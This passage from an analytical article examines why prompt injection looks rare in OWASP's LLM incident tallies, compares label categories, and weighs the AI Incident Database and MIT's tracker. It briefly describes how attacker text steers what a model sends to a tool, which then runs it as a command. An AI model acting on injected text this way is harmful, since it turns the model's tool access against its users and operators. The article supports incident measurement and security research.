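| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
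| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| Misinformation | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |

Prompt injection ranked third here, rather than falling outside the top ten. Ten of the 18 injection cases also involved improper output handling, ten involved excessive agency and seven involved both, so at least 13 had a second label. In a typical chain, an attacker's text shapes what the model sends to a tool, and the tool runs it as a command. The advisory may then record only "command injection", an old type of coding error that can occur without any AI. A classifier that relied on that label, or that had to pick one category for each record, would miss many of these cases.

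The study doesn't prove that OWASP's classifiers made this mistake. Shifat and colleagues studied flaws in one kind of software, their sample is small, and they didn't measure how often attackers used the flaws. About two thirds of the 295 advisories were rated High or Critical, but the researchers don't break the ratings down by OWASP category, so the sample can't show whether injections were more severe than the rest. Still, the study is direct evidence that a database can contain injections that aren't labeled as injections. The poisoning cases mostly concerned components for storing and looking up documents, so they are little help in judging how common backdoors in trained models are.

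The zero for misinformation supports a third rival explanation, that public databases record the harms people can see. A user can post a screenshot of a chatbot's absurd answer and a journalist can check it in minutes, while the victim of an injection may never learn that it happened. Security advisories don't cover false answers, so the cases behind misinformation's high rank in OWASP's records probably came mostly from the AI-harm database, where publicity matters more.

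It is also possible that few attackers have used prompt injection yet, perhaps because stolen passwords and ordinary phishing still work. The low count would then roughly reflect how often prompt injection happens, but it wouldn't mean that an attack is any less severe when it does happen.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different, though most of the necessary data is private.

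| Explanation for the low count | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most injections | Logs from many products that show frequent attempts and few successes, with more successes where protection is weak |
| People miss injections or don't report them | Audits of old logs that find unreported injections; vendors' private reports that outnumber their public entries |
| Records name another flaw or the outcome | A higher injection count when people reread a random sample and label method and outcome separately |
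| Databases collect visible harms | A larger share of injections in confidential reports than in public ones |
| Few attackers use injection | Few attempts in the logs, even for poorly protected products |

Several of the explanations could be true at once. Relabelling would be the easiest test, because OWASP has already collected the records and a few hundred would be enough for a rough estimate. Reporting the vulnerability databases separately from the AI-harm database would also help. The labels probably account for part of the gap, but the effect of strong defences is still a guess.

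### A source that also rates harm

The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI, from self-driving cars to chatbots. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records publicly documented allegations and doesn't independently judge every factual claim. TIME reports that the lack of a comprehensive structure makes trends hard to see. Labelling by hand has been slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents labelled using a detailed taxonomy of harm developed at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

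Researchers at MIT use a language model to classify incidents for their AI Incident Tracker. The model reads the reports on each incident and rates ten types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The tracker has classified 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, and users can sort them by the highest of the ten ratings.

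Unlike OWASP's count, the tracker separates frequency from severity, but its severity ratings are not very reliable. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts independently rated the same 10 incidents, producing 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. MIT attributes the low agreement partly to incomplete reports and to categories that require judgement.

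Several models matched or exceeded that figure when MIT compared their labels with those the experts settled on after discussion. But a model can score above 0.31 and still disagree with the experts often. The study was also very small, and MIT plans a larger one. For now, the tracker is more useful for finding serious cases to read than for comparing the average severity of two categories.

The tracker has the same sampling problem as the database it draws on. MIT warns that reporting is voluntary, reports vary in quality and some sampling bias is inevitable. A rise in average severity could mean that AI is doing more damage, or that contributors have stopped submitting minor cases.

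The tracker also doesn't settle the dispute over misinformation. The three most common of its seven risk domains are discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Misinformation is a separate domain outside the top three. This is compatible with OWASP's ranking, because MIT uses different categories and a chatbot's wrong answer could count as a system failure. A risk can rank near the top in one collection and lower in another partly because of how each defines its categories.

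The tracker is even less useful for studying prompt injection. MIT classifies incidents by harm, legal risk level, cause and subject, none of which identifies injection as the method. *genai-incidents*, a public dataset of incidents involving generative AI, has separate fields for method of attack and severity, and its documentation shows how to list the critical prompt injections of 2026. Researchers can use these fields to count the recorded injections and see how severe they were, but the results would still depend on which injections became public and who rated them.
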